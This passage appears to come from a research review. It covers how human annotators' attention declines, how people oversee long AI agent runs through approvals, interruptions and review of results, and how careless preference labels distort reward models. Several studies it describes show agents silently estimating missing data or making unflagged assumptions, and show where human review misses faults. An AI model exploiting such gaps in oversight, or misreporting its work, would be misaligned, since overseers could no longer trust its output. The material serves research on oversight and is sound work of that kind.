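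### Three students and a falling rate of agreement

*Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora* (Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues, 2026) reports the clearest recent case of decline over weeks. Three students labeled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, their native language, as positive, negative, neutral, mixed or indeterminate. After a short training round, they worked through seven batches of 500 tweets between mid-March and late May. All three finished every batch, so dropouts could not have hidden a decline.

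The researchers measured agreement with Randolph's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected if annotators picked labels at random. Kappa fell from 0.92 in the first batch to 0.60 in the last. With five labels, this means two annotators chose the same label for about 94 percent of tweets in the first batch and 68 percent in the last. Kappa dropped most between the fourth and fifth batches, from 0.82 to 0.64.

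The annotators also repeated the same label in longer runs as the work went on. The average run grew from about 1.4 or 1.5 labels in training to between 1.7 and 1.9 in the last two batches, and the increase was consistent for two of the three students. Abdulmumin and colleagues interpret this as labeling on autopilot.

Longer runs have another possible cause, though. If tweets arrive in random order and an annotator judges each one separately, the expected average run is

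1 / (1 − the sum of the squared shares of each label)

The finished dataset is about 15 percent positive, 42 percent negative and 43 percent neutral, which gives an average run of 1.6 identical labels. An annotator who called 60 percent of tweets neutral, 30 percent negative and 10 percent positive would average 1.85, even without lapses in attention. So runs can lengthen because an annotator has started calling more doubtful tweets neutral. Most disagreements in this dataset were between negative and neutral, and they became more common in the later batches.

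Rushing doesn't explain the decline. The students sped up most between the first and second batches, when agreement was still high, and they spent about as long on tweets they disagreed about as on tweets they agreed about. Tweet length also made little difference.

The strongest predictor of agreement was the time between the first and last student's label for the same tweet. Kappa was 0.98 for tweets that all three students labeled within a minute, and 0.65 when the labels were more than a day apart. The average gap was less than a day in the first two batches but more than 20 days in the last. Abdulmumin and colleagues connect the longer gaps to the academic calendar, since the fifth batch coincided with tests and deadlines and the seventh ran into end-of-semester preparation. If coursework drew the students' attention away, they disengaged, though not necessarily because the labeling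 tired them.

The researchers suggest that people who label at the same time share a context and have similar energy levels. The annotators may also have been in the same room, and the timestamps don't show whether they talked. If they did, agreement in the early batches was artificially high, and some of the later decline came from annotators going back to judging independently.

With only three annotators, if one student's idea of "neutral" shifts, agreement falls in two of the three pairs even though the other two students haven't changed. The pattern may still be common, since Abdulmumin and colleagues note a similar decline in an earlier dataset of tweets in Hausa, Igbo and Yorùbá, whose creators didn't investigate the cause.

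### Order effects that don't require fatigue

Annotators' labels can also depend on what they have just read or answered. *Annotation Sensitivity* (2023) cites an experiment in which people labeled 46.6 percent of tweets as hate speech when asked about hate speech before offensive language, and 39.3 percent when asked about it afterward. Question order changed the result by about 7 points without a long session.

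Annotators for *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025) scored how subjective texts were. One reported that after several highly subjective texts in a row, they tended to score the next one lower than they would have after more objective texts. Each annotator saw the texts in a separately shuffled order, so such effects may have added to the disagreement between annotators.

*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of writing style in research papers, checked whether its two annotators' labels drifted over time. The annotators marked passages they found annoying, working through items in random order with 80 hidden repeats each. One annotator kept the same label on 61 repeats and the other on 67, and neither showed a significant shift toward or away from "annoying". The first annotator's rate of "annoying" labels was flat after the first fifth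 of the work. The second annotator's rate rose from 5.6 to 10 percent for one group of papers, but the increase happened between two batches labeled on different days, and the rate was flat within each batch. Viewed only as an overall trend, this jump could have been mistaken for gradual fatigue.

Changes in effort are also hard to interpret. *In Crowd Veritas* (2025) reports that people who judged the truthfulness of statements spent far longer on the first statements than on the last, and made fewer web searches as they went. Quality was also lower in later batches, where workers spent less time. The paper lists fatigue, boredom and learning as possible reasons. Fewer searches could mean that workers had become better at finding evidence or had stopped looking for it.

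### Preference labels for language models

Direct evidence about people who compare language model responses is much scarcer. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) point out in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that the available datasets usually omit time on task, breaks and workload, and don't reliably identify who gave each label. They propose that prolonged strain, such as from distressing content, could shift which responses annotators prefer. If so, preferences should drift within a session even after researchers account for the topic, the model version and any change in instructions. The paper doesn't test this hypothesis on annotators.

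Others have had to assume how annotators decline. Tu, Yu and colleagues (2019), in *Attention-Aware Answers of the Crowd*, model a typical worker's attention as rising and then falling as they complete more tasks. The simulations in *Improving annotator selection in Active Learning* (2025) raise an annotator's fatigue each time the annotator passes a set number of annotations. Results from such models show what effects fatigue would have, but aren't evidence that it occurs.

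*Intuitionistic Fuzzy Sets for Large Language Model Data Annotation* (2025) reports that the quality of preference labels declined over long sessions. It compared a simple choice between two responses, a five-point scale and a new format based on fuzzy sets, and found significantly less decline with the new format. But only five people used each format, so differences between individuals could explain much of the result.

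Annotators sometimes read only part of a response even when they have barely started, so partial reading alone doesn't show that they are tired. In *Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025), 300 people each compared just 10 pairs of responses. The text was blurred until they moved the mouse over it, which let the researchers track what they read. People often skipped the ends of responses, especially of the response they went on to reject.

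Reading less didn't necessarily make annotators' labels worse. Annotators who agreed with each other had read 58 percent of the words on average, and those who disagreed had read 57 percent, an insignificant difference. Even careful readers don't pause on every word. Annotators who disagreed also read slightly more slowly, probably because they found the choice harder. Someone who stops reading after an obvious factual error has read enough to reject the response, but someone who habitually stops early would miss a serious fault in the last paragraph of an otherwise good answer.

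The annotators in *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) remained fairly consistent, though their task was small. They rated the similarity of two model responses on a five-point scale. When they saw pairs again after a substantial delay, with the responses in reverse order, they repeated their exact rating of overall similarity in 16 of 24 cases. They also gave the top score in 46 of 48 attention checks, in which the two responses were identical.

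### Why inconsistency need not be fatigue

In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found much less consistency in two larger datasets. In PRISM, people scored chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, they rated how harmful prompts were. The same person's scores for similar items differed by at least 15 points on a 100-point scale in 20 percent of pairs in PRISM and 36 percent in PluriHarms. Some gaps in PluriHarms were reasonable, because four of its seven pairs of similar prompts differed in meaning. But even when the meaning was the same, 16.7 percent of ratings differed by more than 30 points. One person gave a harm rating of 100 to a request for help sabotaging a nuclear reactor and 0 to a reworded version.

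The researchers then examined 44 cases in PRISM in which someone gave clearly different scores to identical exchanges. They classed 25 as non-attitudes, meaning the person had no real preference to report. For example, one annotator scored a chatbot's reply to "Hello" as 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classed another 14 as constructed preferences, which people form on the spot from whatever seems relevant at the time. For instance, a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model can seem balanced to someone one day and evasive the next.

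Neither explanation requires fatigue, since a fully rested person can lack an opinion or weigh the same considerations differently on another day. The standard model of comparisons also predicts some inconsistency. If an attentive annotator prefers the first response with probability p, the chance of making the same choice on two separate occasions is

p² + (1 − p)²

If an annotator independently favors one response with probability p each time, they will make the same choice twice 58 percent of the time when p is 0.7 and about 75 percent when p is 0.85. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) found similar rates when ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days. They favored the same response again in 58.6 percent of cases where they had first called it slightly better, and in 73.9 percent where they had called it much better. The original task took only about half an hour, so close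 choices are a more plausible explanation for the reversals than exhaustion.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that inattention cannot fully explain their results, because people who passed attention checks were inconsistent too, and inconsistency depended on the wording and type of content. But passing a check shows only that someone was attentive at that moment, and a careless click on a trivial greeting would look just like a non-attitude. The analysis also didn't include time on task, so it can't show whether contradictions became more common late in a session.

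In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of annotators rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half did, and removing highly inconsistent annotators reversed the majority verdict on harm for 18.6 percent of prompts. The scale may create part of the link between consistency and higher ratings, since someone who rates almost everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. The consistent annotators were therefore not necessarily more attentive or more accurate.

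### Which working conditions show a decline

Evidence that annotators get worse within a sitting comes mainly from people labeling images rapidly for several hours, and Liao and colleagues found this decline in only one of the two datasets they studied. Over weeks, agreement fell among students who had to fit subjective judgments around their coursework. The Visual Genome workers did mostly factual tasks and could rest or leave whenever they liked. Their accuracy didn't fall, but their phrases became slightly less varied, and their pay didn't depend on variety.

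Comparing language model responses is more like the students' task, because there is often no correct answer to check a label against. Annotators may also be less free to leave than workers on an open marketplace. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk cite reports of high daily volumes and pressure to keep working while distressed, although these come mainly from content moderation. The stability that Hata and colleagues found is therefore weak evidence that a preference annotator on a long shift judges the last comparison as carefully as the first.

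## How people review long agent runs

A person reviewing a software agent's work may face hundreds of commands, file changes and messages from a single task, whereas an annotator comparing two short chatbot responses can read both in full. Reviewers also usually want the task finished, because the agent is doing their work. Most are users or their colleagues, and they become trainers only if a developer later trains an agent on their approvals, interruptions or ratings.

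### Why long runs are hard to judge

*LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) contains 1,140 failed runs in which agents tried to fix software, plan trips or use websites. The runs averaged 156 recorded steps. For each run, human annotators identified the earliest decisive error that the agent never repaired. The median run continued for 48 steps after this error, and 28 percent of runs continued for more than 100.

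In one run, a travel-planning agent recorded the price of one night's lodging as the total for two nights. It later checked the plan and corrected a different mistake in the budget, but left the lodging total wrong. A reviewer who read only the later steps would have seen what looked like careful checking.

Reviewers also have to find the errors that decide a run's outcome among many that don't. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), annotators reviewed 50 failed runs totaling 1,373 steps. Each run had one critical error, about one per 27 steps. The annotators also marked 331 other mistakes, some of which the agent repaired and some of which lay dormant. Because all these runs failed, critical errors must be even rarer in the work of an agent that usually succeeds.

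Reading long runs in full is often impractical. The failed web-search runs in *SearchAuditor* (2026) averaged 73 messages and about 65,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), roughly the length of a short novel. The researchers thought reading each one from start to finish would be too slow, so they had an AI model suggest likely trouble spots for the annotators to check.

Reviewers may also see little reason to look closely. For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 regular AI users about times when they had accepted its work without careful evaluation. One cared only that the agent reached the goal, whatever commands it used. Another scrolled through YouTube while a coding agent worked. A third satisficed, examining the AI's work at first and stopping once it seemed to be doing a good job. Some participants deliberately checked less, while others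 realized they were checking less only when something went wrong.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers oversee an agent before it starts by restricting what it may do and planning the work with it. Once the agent is running, a person can approve each action, watch and interrupt, or judge only the result. Approval requires a decision at every step, but the person can click without reading the request. Someone who watches leaves no record unless they interrupt, so their silence, like a trainer's, could mean approval or inattention. Someone who judges only the result sees whether the task looks finished, but not how the agent got there.

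### Approving each action

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, asks by default before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accept 93 percent of these requests. The company warns of approval fatigue, in which people who have approved many requests stop paying close attention to them. This inattention may come from learning that the requests are almost always harmless rather than from tiredness, in which case rest may not help.

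Research on other kinds of software makes such a decline plausible. People pay less attention to warnings that they see repeatedly, as *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) notes in its review of earlier studies. But the 93 percent figure doesn't show that Claude Code's users behave this way. Let q be the share of requests that a user ought to refuse. As before, H is the share of these that the user does refuse, and F is the share of acceptable requests that the user refuses by mistake. Then

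approval rate = 1 − qH − (1 − q)F

Very different users can produce the same rate:

| User | q | H | F | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Examines every request and makes no mistakes | 7% | 100% | 0% | 93% |
| Misses most of the bad requests | 20% | 35% | 0% | 93% |
| Refuses at random without reading | 1% | 7% | 7% | 93% |

To tell these users apart, a researcher would have to know which requests deserved refusal. The 93 percent figure is also a single average, so it can't show the change over time that approval fatigue implies.

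People also approve bad requests for reasons other than inattention. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make these decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving, rather than growing trust. Some requests also give the user too little information. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyzed 290 incident reports and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had turned on automatic approval, and in 31 the request didn't make clear what the action would do. For example, even a fully attentive user could approve a request to run a setup script, because it looks routine, but the script can contain any code. Because the analysis covers only incidents, it can't show how often people approve such requests without harm.

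Unlike usage figures, an experiment can mix requests known to be bad with ordinary ones. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) asked people without software backgrounds to supervise a simulated assistant for a day of email, travel and shopping. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for its tasks and 7 went beyond them, such as reading private messages or buying an airport lounge pass.

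The 34 participants who had to approve every action blocked 59.6 percent of the unnecessary ones and allowed 94.1 percent of the necessary ones. Treating these averages as a hit rate of 0.596 and a false-alarm rate of 0.059 gives a sensitivity (d') of 1.81 and a criterion (c) of 0.66. Participants could tell the two kinds of action apart reasonably well, but they leaned toward approval. They may have approved some unnecessary actions because they wanted them. For example, 30 of the 34 let the assistant call the airport to confirm a flight, which nobody had asked for but many travelers would welcome. Excluding that action, they blocked 68 percent of the unnecessary ones.

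Another 44 participants received only ten requests, including all seven unnecessary actions, because an AI model had already approved the other eight actions. They blocked 53.9 percent of the seven, slightly less than the group that received all 18 requests. They should have blocked more if the extra routine requests had made people careless. But even the people who decided on all 18 actions took less than two and a half minutes, so the comparison is weak evidence about a working day with hundreds of requests.

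### Watching and interrupting

The following figures from Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) also show how Claude Code users change with experience. A turn is one stretch of the agent's work, which ends when the agent finishes or asks a question, or when the user stops it.

| Measure | Newer users | Experienced users |
|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% (fewer than 50 sessions) | Over 40% (by 750 sessions) |
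| Turns that the user interrupts | 5% (around 10 sessions) | About 9% |

Anthropic interprets the rise in automatic approval as a change of strategy rather than disengagement, because experienced users also interrupt more, and someone who had stopped paying attention should interrupt less. New users check each action in advance and seldom need to stop the agent partway through, while experienced users let it work and step in when something goes wrong or needs a new direction.

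This interpretation is reasonable, and part of the change follows from how the program works. A user who has turned off approval requests can't refuse them, so interrupting the agent is the main way left to stop a bad action. The same objection could be recorded as a refusal for one user and an interruption for another.

More interruptions don't necessarily mean better supervision. In Anthropic's sample, 32 percent of interruptions supplied missing technical context or a correction. In another 17 percent, the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much, and in 7 percent the user had already received enough help. The share of turns interrupted also depends on how long they last. Someone who interrupts once every 20 minutes interrupts 5 percent of one-minute turns but 10 percent of two-minute turns. If experienced users give the agent longer jobs, that share could rise even if they watch no more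 closely.

Experienced users may also have been different from the start. The data on experience cover people who signed up after September 19, 2025, and Anthropic published its analysis five months later. To reach 750 sessions in that time, a person had to average about five a day. Like the annotators who stayed for 100 tasks, these users chose to continue, so the figures don't show how a typical beginner will change.

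Less intervention can also be appropriate. Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while Claude Code's success rate on their most challenging tasks doubled. The higher success rate makes it more likely that the agent needed less help, as with the robot arm that placed its drive in every test.

People can interrupt an agent to correct a mistake only if they notice it in time. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked 12 employees of a large technology company to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI, an agent that uses a web browser. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. The price depends on whether the family lives in Washington State, and the agent assumed that they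 didn't. Only two participants noticed this assumption. The agent had asked one of them about it, and the other happened to be watching at the right moment.

Most participants said they wanted to do other things while the agent worked and review its work later. That saves time, but it means they inspect the finished work instead of watching the agent do it.

### Judging the finished result

Of the 12 completed attempts at the aquarium task, ten gave a wrong answer. In six, the agent couldn't find the youth ticket price and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. Many people looked mainly at the final answer and opened the record of the agent's steps only if something seemed unlikely. One participant saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website but trusted it anyway.

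In a second study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues gave 12 people an agent's finished answers, each with one of three kinds of summary. Participants recognized wrong answers 39 percent of the time with a flowchart of the agent's steps, and 65 percent of the time with a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so differences in task difficulty may explain part of the gap. People who accepted a wrong answer often said they did so because the agent's process seemed reasonable.

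The researchers then built a new interface around requirements and assumptions and tested it with 12 people. Participants found errors faster, but their overall accuracy didn't meaningfully improve. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right. A clearer summary can therefore save reviewers time without making their reviews more reliable, and it may make a mistaken approval feel better justified.

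### Silent faults and visible failures

After their interviews, Dissanayake and colleagues tested how well people find faults that aren't flagged. They asked 36 people aged 19 to 35 to complete six short programming tasks with a coding agent, in two rounds of three. In each round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a silent fault that the automatic checks missed, and one that visibly failed the checks and came with a comment explaining what was wrong.

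Participants had to pass the checks before they could submit their work. The researchers told them in advance that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples or ask the agent questions.

In one task, the program had to add up a customer's charges, but the agent's code ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't reveal the error, but a reviewer could find it by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should give a balance of zero.

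The researchers traced how far participants got with each silent fault:

| Stage | Round 1 (36 tasks) | Round 2 (35 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Did more than the required check | 33 | 32 |
| Examined a risk related to the task's requirements | 18 | 22 |
| Produced evidence that exposed the fault | 15 | 20 |
| Recognized the fault | 11 | 19 |
| Resolved the fault | 10 (27.8%) | 18 (51.4%) |

The last row includes two faults that participants resolved without going through the earlier stages.

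Participants did some extra checking in 92 percent of the tasks but resolved the fault in only 39 percent. They most often went wrong in choosing what to check, and many reran an existing example or asked the agent to check its own work. In five cases they produced evidence of the fault but didn't recognize it. Counting any extra check as attention would overestimate how closely participants examined the code.

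Participants' confidence ratings were almost as high for faults they missed as for faults they resolved. In 34 of the 43 misses with a confidence rating (79 percent), the rating was 4 or 5 out of 5. Many participants seem to have trusted the passing checks, and Dhanorkar likewise reports that professional developers use test results as guarantees that code is correct.

Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent fault and 5.8 minutes on those in which they didn't. The difference doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more, because fixing a fault also takes time. Successful reviewers also spent more of their time not typing (62 percent compared with 43 percent), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Someone watching for keystrokes might have mistaken these pauses for disengagement.

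Skill mattered as well as attention. Beginners resolved 17 percent of silent faults, intermediate programmers 39 percent and advanced programmers 57 percent, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Someone who can't follow the code may miss a fault even when they look carefully.

Participants' performance nearly doubled from the first round to the second, although growing fatigue would be expected to lower it. Their physiological arousal declined gradually over the session, but they still found more faults. They had seen the results of their first three tasks before starting the next three, and one participant said that an unexpected failure made them suspect a trap and check more thoroughly. Practice could also have helped, and the experiment can't separate its effect from that of seeing the results because there was no group that received none.

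The researchers expected a visible failure to make people more careful afterward, but participants resolved about the same share of silent faults before the visible failure in a round (39 percent) as after it (40 percent). The timing may have mattered, though. Participants caught 12 of 24 silent faults (50 percent) that came directly after the failure, but only 1 of 11 (9 percent) when one correct task came in between.

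One success may have been enough to make people relax again. But the 11 tasks came from only six people, and the difference between the two groups was barely significant (p = 0.046). The tasks also varied greatly in difficulty. Participants resolved the easiest silent fault 75 percent of the time and the hardest 8 percent, though the difference between the groups remained significant after adjusting for this. The paper's overall figure for faults after a failure implies 14 catches, but the two groups add up to 13, so one of the counts is probably slightly off. Dissanayake and colleagues call the result suggestive. If it holds up in a larger experiment, it would be a case of people paying less attention within minutes because the agent appeared to succeed, long before they had time to tire.

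### Where in the material a fault appears

A reviewer's attention may also depend on where they are in the material. The best evidence comes from code review, in which a programmer examines a colleague's changes before they join a project's shared code. A set of submitted changes, called a pull request, can affect many files. Common review tools list the files alphabetically, and most reviewers start at the top.

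In *First Come First Served*, Fregnan, Braz and colleagues (2022) analyzed 219,476 pull requests from 138 software projects and found that files shown later drew fewer comments. The pattern remained after they accounted for the amount of code changed, the number of people commenting, and test files, which tend to come late in the alphabet and attract few comments.

Later files might still have contained fewer problems, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They asked 106 people to review five short files, with one planted error in the first file and a different one in the last. For about half the participants, they swapped the two faulty files.

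| Planted error | Found in the first file | Found in the last file |
|---|---|---|
| Condition that left out one case | 34 of 56 (61%) | 18 of 50 (36%) |
| Missing "break" instruction | 26 of 50 (52%) | 24 of 56 (43%) |

The odds of finding the left-out case were 64 percent lower in the last file. For the missing instruction, the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.346). Participants had the first file on screen for 8.6 minutes on average and the last for 6.1 minutes. About three-quarters of them didn't think a file's position had affected what they found.

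The files were only about 50 lines each, so exhaustion is an unlikely explanation. Reviewers may have stopped once they felt they had done enough, or found it harder to keep the earlier files in mind. Fregnan and colleagues also excluded anyone who left no remarks and spent less than ten minutes on the review, so the results leave out some of the least engaged people.

Position has a less clear effect on how many faults reach the finished software. Rahman, Codabux and Roy (2026), in *Does Order Matter?*, examined 330,343 pull requests and checked whether the next change to each file was part of a bug fix. It was for 56.7 percent of files in first position and 61.5 percent in thirtieth. The overall effect of position was very small, with faulty and other files differing by 0.044 standard deviations. Only a very large pull request has a thirtieth file, so the size of the change could explain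 some of the increase. The measure is also loose, since it counts more than half of the files as faulty.

Size had a clearer effect on comments. In the same study, each additional file in a pull request lowered by about 8.7 percent the odds that any given file would receive a comment. At that rate, the odds for a file in a pull request of 12 files are about 60 percent lower than in a pull request of two. This can happen even if the reviewer doesn't tire during the review, because there is more to look at.

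Agent runs are long, and people struggle to locate errors in them even when they are trying. Zhang and colleagues compared 310 pairs of independent judgments about where a run had gone wrong. The two annotators chose exactly the same step in 40.3 percent of pairs and came within five steps of each other in 50.3 percent. In 38.1 percent of pairs, they were more than 20 steps apart.

These annotators worked under favorable conditions. They were computer science graduate students, they knew that every run had failed, and they had AI-written summaries to help them navigate. An ordinary user doesn't know in advance that there is an error to find. The annotators for *TRAJDEBUG* only had to say whether each step contained an error, but they also reached only moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.54).

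Disagreement this large limits how much reviewer error can be attributed to inattention. A reviewer who blames the wrong step may have read the entire run but misunderstood how one step led to another. Neither study measured whether annotators became less accurate toward the end of a run, so the code-review experiment is still the closest evidence on that point.

### More code and thinner review

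As agents produce more code, people review a smaller share of it. *On Autopilot?* (2026), a study of open-source projects, found that 79 percent of accepted pull requests from people working with AI received no review or comment from anyone else. The contributors may have checked the code themselves, but these data would not show it.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that, across 224 organizations, pull requests with signs of AI use were a median of 8.1 percentage points less likely to receive a human review. The gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific people may have produced it.

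*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) avoids some of these problems by following a single software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of completed pull requests per engineer with the help of AI. The study covers 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company approached its goal in the tenth month, by which time it attributed about 90 percent of pull requests to AI.

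The number of pull requests grew to 3.1 times its early-2025 level, but the number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 percent, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39 to 21 percent. The share reviewed by AI programs rose from about 19 to 84 percent.

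The median reviewer continued to comment on about three pull requests a month, while the number they approved without comment roughly doubled. Reviewers seem to have done as much detailed review as before and approved most of the extra work without comment. Detailed review covered a smaller share of the code because there was more code, so these figures don't show that individual reviewers were putting in less effort.

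If this thinner review had let many more serious faults through, developers should have had to undo a larger share of the changes. Instead, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix within two weeks than with a new feature. This is significant evidence against the assumption that less human review quickly leads to worse software. The automated reviewers may have caught many of the faults, or the comments people no longer had time to write may seldom have prevented serious ones.

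Reversals are a coarse measure, however. As He and colleagues point out, they miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. A growing number of pull requests can also hide an increase in reversals. The number of reversals per developer did rise, but more slowly than the amount of work. Developers also reverse a change only after somebody discovers that it is wrong. The silent faults in the programming experiment passed every automatic check, and most of the people who submitted them were confident that their code was correct. A company could accumulate such faults for some time before its reversal rate rose.

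## What careless and uneven labels teach an agent

When developers train an agent on people's judgments, a fault that a reviewer misses becomes a training example in which the fault earned approval. One such example hardly matters among thousands, so the effect on the agent depends on how these mistakes accumulate, and especially on whether they favor some outputs over others.

### Lapses in the Bradley-Terry model

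The formula that links comparisons to rewards comes from the Bradley-Terry model, as Lambert explains. If people prefer one output to another with probability p, it implies

reward gap = ln(p / (1 − p))

Now suppose that p is the probability that an attentive annotator picks the better output, a is the attention rate, as before, and b is the probability that a lapse happens to pick the better output. The labels then show

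observed preference = a × p + (1 − a) × b

The reward model fits this mixture, because the labels don't reveal p by itself.

If annotators choose at random when their attention lapses, b is 0.5. Suppose an attentive annotator picks the better output 90 percent of the time, which implies a reward gap of 2.20. With an attention rate of 0.6, the observed preference for the better output drops to 0.74. The better output still scores higher, but the gap shrinks to 1.05, less than half its original size.

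Lapses can also bias labels in one direction. If the worse output looks more polished, someone who only glances at the pair might pick the better one just 20 percent of the time. If attentive annotators prefer the better output 70 percent of the time, an attention rate of 0.6 gives an observed preference of exactly 0.5, and the reward model learns no difference. At lower attention rates, the preference reverses. At a rate of 0.4, the better output wins only 40 percent of comparisons, and the model learns to score it 0.41 lower than the worse one.

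The following table shows how the two kinds of lapse affect easy and difficult pairs at an attention rate of 0.6:

| Attentive preference (p) | Gap if always attentive | Gap with random lapses (b = 0.5) | Gap with biased lapses (b = 0.2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 0.41 | 0.24 | −0.24 |
| 0.70 | 0.85 | 0.49 | 0 |
| 0.90 | 2.20 | 1.05 | 0.49 |
| 0.99 | 4.60 | 1.35 | 0.73 |

Random lapses shrink large score gaps the most. At this attention rate, the worse output gets 20 percent of the votes from guesses alone, so no gap can exceed ln 4, or 1.39. A dangerous answer and a poor one therefore receive more similar scores than they should. As attention falls, biased lapses reverse the closest pairs first. The preference vanishes when the attention rate equals (0.5 − b) / (p − b), which is 0.75 for the pair in the first row and 0.43 for the pair in the third.

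Uneven attention adds another distortion, even when all lapses are random. Suppose attentive annotators would reject each of two faults 90 percent of the time (p = 0.9). The first occurs in short answers, which annotators examine 95 percent of the time, and the second occurs near the end of long answers, a part they examine 40 percent of the time. The learned gaps are 1.99 for the first fault and 0.66 for the second, so an agent that had to choose between them would learn to commit the second.

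### Experiments with deliberately wrong labels

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tested how much wrong labels damage real reward models. Wu took a public dataset of chatbot response comparisons, swapped the winner and loser in a random share of pairs, and trained two networks on the result. Swapping a given share of labels has the same average effect as guessing on twice that share, because half of all guesses match the original label.

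The smaller network, with 86 million parameters, lost half of its average reward gap when Wu swapped 16.3 percent of the labels, which corresponds to an attention rate of 0.67. For a pair with p at 0.9, the formula predicts a similar loss, from 2.20 to 1.21. The larger network, with 2 billion parameters, lost half of its gap only at 32.6 percent, or an attention rate of 0.35. The formula predicts a larger loss, since a perfectly fitted model would keep at most 35 percent of any gap at that rate. The difference may arise because a network that fits many pairs at once doesn't match the votes on each pair exactly.

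Accuracy changed much less than the gaps between scores. When Wu swapped 10 percent of the labels, the share of pairs that the model ranked correctly fell by only 0.9 percentage points. A smaller gap doesn't change which output scores higher, so a developer who checked only accuracy would see little sign of a problem.

Wu then used the damaged models to choose between responses. For each of 200 prompts, a language model wrote 64 candidates, and each reward model picked the one it scored highest. A reward model trained on the original labels then judged the picks. When half of the labels had been swapped, the damaged model's pick from 64 candidates was no better than a random one, even though its own score for its pick kept rising as the number of candidates grew. Because the judge was a reward model, the test measures agreement with the original labels and is only indirect evidence of what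 people want.

Which labels were wrong mattered as well as how many. Wu reversed 30 percent of the labels, either on the pairs with the smallest reward gaps or on those with the largest. Errors on the close pairs nearly destroyed the reward signal, while errors on the clear pairs left it largely intact. This is worrying because people have the least reason to resist a shortcut when two outputs seem about equally good. But Wu reversed every label in the chosen group, whereas an annotator who guessed on close pairs would get only about half of them wrong.

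Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) tested in *B-Pref* how wrong labels affect an agent's behavior. They trained simulated robots to walk, press a button and sweep an object into place, using computer programs as teachers. One program gave the wrong answer in 10 percent of comparisons, which is equivalent to guessing at random on 20 percent. The two learning algorithms they tested did fairly well with accurate teachers but often poorly with teachers that could be wrong. The error rate stayed constant during training, so the experiment doesn't show what happens when a teacher gets worse as the robot improves.

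### Which outputs lapses favor

If careless annotators favor any feature, it may well be length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) cites several studies in which annotators tended to choose the longer response. According to *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (2023), they do so until the response becomes repetitive.

A preference for length isn't necessarily a lapse, because a longer answer may contain more useful information. *Reward Bias Substitution* also describes attempts to remove the influence of length from reward models. The attempts made the models less accurate overall and more than doubled their failures on questions where people wanted the longer answer. To show that lapses favor length, a study would have to compare the choices of people who had read both responses with those of people who hadn't. The value of 0.2 for b is therefore an illustration, not an estimate.

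Reward models can exaggerate the preferences in their training labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) tested models on pairs of responses designed to isolate features such as structure and wordiness. The models favored the more structured response 89.5 percent of the time and the wordier one 60.1 percent of the time. For vague language and jargon, their choices differed from people's in more than half of cases.

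Even random errors can make a reward model depend more on length. In Wu's experiment, the correlation between length and reward rose from 0.16 with the original labels to 0.39 with half of them swapped, although the paper names the two coefficients differently, so they may not be exactly comparable. Labels that are half wrong carry no information about length or anything else, so the tendency to reward length must come from the network or its training procedure, and it becomes visible once the labels no longer outweigh it.

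### Why more labels don't help

With more labels, a reward model estimates the observed preference more precisely, but that preference differs from the attentive one. In the example with random lapses, the estimate would fall between about 0.65 and 0.83 with 100 labels, and between 0.73 and 0.75 with 10,000. Both ranges exclude the attentive preference of 0.9, so the extra labels would only increase confidence in a wrong estimate.

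More labels help identify the better output if lapses are random. A single label in that example is right 74 percent of the time, and a majority vote of 11 annotators is right 96 percent of the time. If lapses are biased, more labels can make the majority vote less accurate. When the better output wins only 40 percent of comparisons, a majority of 11 annotators picks the worse one 75 percent of the time, and a majority of 101 picks it 98 percent of the time.

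Removing either distortion requires knowing a and b. If the true rate of random answers is 40 percent, correcting for the 10 percent that Christiano and colleagues assumed raises the gap only from 1.05 to 1.19, far short of 2.20. If the lapses are biased, even the correct rate would not be enough, because a program that treated them as coin flips would still count a 50–50 split as a tie.

### Rater states that survive averaging

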